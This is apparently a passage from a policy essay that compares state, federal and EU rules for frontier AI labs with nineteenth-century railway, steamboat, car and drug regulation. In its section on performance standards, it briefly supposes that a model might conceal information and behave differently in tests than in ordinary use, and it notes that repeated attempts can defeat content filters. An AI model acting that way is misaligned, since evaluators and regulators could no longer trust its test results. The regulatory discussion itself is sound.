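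OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 9 October 2026 shows why this matters. According to the Associated Press, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

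Both sides could be partly right. A lab has good reasons to control who shares details of an unreleased model, and an employee may break a reasonable rule while trying to help an evaluator. But as long as the lab decides what evaluators may see, it can limit what they learn by disciplining the people who talk to them. Railway inspectors avoided this problem after 1871 because they could summon a signalman themselves.

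California's law protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. Private evaluators such as METR are not on that list. Adding them would help, provided the law also required them to keep trade secrets confidential.

Illinois will give outsiders a right of access, though for a narrower purpose. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's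 report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit requirement as going significantly further than the other two states' laws.

The auditor checks whether the lab has met the law's transparency requirements and followed its own framework, but doesn't judge whether the framework is good enough. A similar auditor at the Great Northern of Ireland in 1889 might have found guards breaking the company's rules about leaving their vans. But the auditor could have passed the time interval and the simple vacuum brake, because the company's rules allowed both.

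### Delaying a release or ordering a safeguard

Only the EU has a general power like the one Parliament gave the Board of Trade in 1889. Its AI Office can require a developer to correct a fault or reduce a risk, and in serious cases can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The office can therefore object to a developer's safeguards as well as to missing paperwork.

The US government has instead used something like the Board's older power to delay the opening of a line. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.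 A Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), describes the result as licensing in practice.

This power is strong because a finished model that a lab cannot sell is expensive, just as an unopened railway was. Railway companies, however, knew what the inspectors would look for, because the Board sent out its requirements in advance. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework in early November 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials are looking for the right dangers or treating rival labs equally. Channing objected to the Board's use of delay, arguing that Parliament should have given it the authority openly, and his objection applies here too.

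The states cannot easily fill the gap. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Is there anything proven to require?

The main objection to requiring safeguards by law is that few AI safeguards have worked for years. When Parliament acted in 1889, the automatic brake that won the Newark trials was 17 years old and the block system covered more than nine tenths of British double track. A law that made labs adopt today's best safeguard might commit them to one that will not work on next year's models.

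But the railway evidence was less complete than this comparison suggests. When the Royal Commission recommended its 500-yard stopping rule in 1877, the Westinghouse automatic brake was only about five years old and few companies used it. The commission could still recommend the rule because it specified a stopping distance rather than a type of brake, and a week of trials had shown that trains could stop within that distance. Parliament's twelve-year delay afterwards had little to do with missing evidence.

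A performance standard for AI is harder to write. A law could require every lab to block all but 4.4 per cent of attempts to get dangerous help on a regulator's test, the rate Anthropic's filters achieved in an early evaluation. But if each attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 16 times would probably succeed at least once. In practice, attempts are not independent, and a lab can ban a user who keeps trying. People also invent new tricks to defeat the filters, whereas nobody was trying to defeat the brakes at Newark. A model that conceals information might also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

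A regulator would therefore need to revise its test often, and a good score would be weaker evidence than a short stopping distance was. The test would still identify a lab that had done hardly any work on the problem.

Some useful requirements do not depend on a new invention. A law could set a minimum time for outside testing, or require a lab to protect its models from theft and keep records of what they do. These measures are closer to the handholds on freight cars than to air brakes, because they are simple and useful whatever other companies do. A lab may still leave them out unless a law requires them.

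### Steamboats, medicines and red flags

Other industrial rules offer warnings in both directions. Lindsey's *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review essay, compares several of them with SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

American steamboats often exploded. The Steamboat Act of 1838 required them to pass inspection and carry "suitable" lifeboats, but did not define what was safe or suitable. Local judges appointed the inspectors, and many people who understood boilers had a financial interest in making them. Standards varied from place to place and disasters continued. Thirty-three days after a fire on the *Henry Clay* in 1852, Congress passed a much more detailed law. It specified boiler materials and pressure tests and required licences for pilots and engineers.

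But enforcement stayed local, and in 1865 the badly repaired and hugely overloaded *Sultana* blew up, killing more than 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress created a central Steamboat Inspection Service that could write rules, license crews and investigate accidents. Lindsey thinks AI also needs precise rules and a central regulator with technical expertise.

Precise rules can do harm, however, when lawmakers misjudge where a technology is going. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, with someone walking at least 60 yards ahead carrying a red flag. Parliament had in mind steam engines that could weigh 14 tons and frighten horses. The rules still applied when inventors built much lighter motor cars, until Parliament dropped the flag and raised the limit to 14 miles an hour in 1896. Lindsey reports the common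 view that the law made Britain lose its early lead in cars, though its effect is hard to separate from other differences between Britain and its rivals.

These examples differ in how much lawmakers knew. By 1852 Congress had seen many boilers explode and knew roughly why, while Parliament in 1865 was guessing about a machine that hardly anyone owned. The Board of Trade avoided guessing about railways by asking only for equipment that leading companies had already proved. For AI, it would be safer to put detailed rules in regulations that an expert agency can change than in a statute that may last 30 years.

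Lindsey also criticises thresholds based on computing power. By early 2025, Anthropic had reportedly trained Claude 3.7 with just under 10²⁶ operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. A developer with a more efficient method could build a dangerous model without reaching the threshold. The three states still kept the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature would have to pass them.

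Lindsey's example from medicine fits SB 53 even better than it fits the vetoed bill. The federal Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 prohibited makers from lying about a medicine's ingredients, but they could still claim it cured cancer. Under SB 53, a lab may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk from its models or about whether it follows its framework, but no official has to agree that the framework would prevent a catastrophe.

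### Audits, insurance and rules written by the industry

If officials don't know enough to choose safeguards, other people might choose or at least check them. Illinois has chosen private auditors, but there may not be enough qualified ones. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that delaying the audits until 2028 gives people about a year and a half to build the expertise. The audits would be more valuable if a regulator set the standard that auditors checked against.

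Liability would leave the choice of safeguards to the labs and make them pay for the harm they cause. Insurers might then inspect labs and charge the careless ones more. Mark Thomas, a law student, doubts that this would prevent catastrophes. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), he argues that labs will discount a disaster too large for them ever to pay for, as a nearly bankrupt railway might have done.

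Insurance does not solve this, because insurers also have limits. Thomas reports that the whole pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, while a single airliner may carry cover of $750 million to $2 billion. The state AI laws set the threshold for catastrophic property damage at $1 billion. Insurers of ordinary computer systems have recently made their customers safer, but mainly by insisting on well-known measures such as prompt software updates. That approach could help with careless labs, but it would not provide a way to control a model more capable than any before it.

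Liability is still useful for smaller accidents. In 1908 Congress raised what a worker's death cost a railway, which gave companies a reason to prevent accidents that no inspector had thought of. The New York and Illinois laws do not let victims sue over violations, but they leave other legal claims in place.

Thomas prefers to let the industry write binding rules under government supervision, as American stockbrokers do. Every brokerage must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, which writes rules, examines its more than 3,000 member firms and can expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its major rules and hears appeals. Minor rule changes can take effect at once, which is much faster than passing a law. For AI, Thomas would have Congress require frontier labs to join a similar body, built on the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary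 group that includes every major lab except xAI.

If a new model scored above the forum's danger threshold on a test of biological knowledge, the lab would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were poor, the lab would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the forum could suspend it and fine the lab, and the government agency could step in if the forum did nothing. Every member would face the same rule, so a careful lab would not lose customers to a careless one.

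American couplers are a good precedent, though Thomas does not mention them. The industry chose the design, and Congress made automatic couplers compulsory. If the railways failed to agree on a standard height, the Interstate Commerce Commission would set one. An AI law would need a similar fallback, because an industry left to itself may put off the choice for years, as the car builders did.

Labs might write rules to suit themselves, much as the London and North Western kept buying a brake that its own superintendent partly owned. To prevent this, Thomas would add independent directors and protect whistleblowers. He also points out that companies already influence policy through private lobbying. But an AI body might have only a dozen members, each rich, politically powerful and with a seat on the board. The body could work only if the agency supervising it had enough experts of its own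 to reject a bad rule.

### Large firms and slower releases

Critics of SB 1047 feared that only large companies could afford to comply with safety rules. Lindsey cites the Meat Inspection Act of 1906 as a precedent. Large meatpackers came to support it after a scandal damaged their sales, on condition that taxpayers paid for the inspectors. The rules then burdened their smaller competitors more.

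The $500 million revenue threshold answers most of this objection for the state AI laws by sparing smaller companies, much as the Light Railways Act spared small rural lines. Thomas adds that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance is unlikely to keep anyone out. But the threshold also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model from publishing a framework, and the California legislature acknowledged that it might need another law for such developers. Companies working in several states also face different reporting deadlines and offices. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's 72-hour deadline creates another state standard alongside California's 15 days, though a lab could meet the shorter deadline everywhere.

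The state laws should hardly slow useful work, because a developer may publish its safety report on the day it releases the model. A compulsory testing period would slow it more, and some people would be worse off if doctors or security teams would otherwise have used the model during that period. But a lab that waits alone risks losing its lead. Requiring every lab to wait for the same period would remove most of that risk, though a lab could still lose its lead to competitors in countries without the rule.
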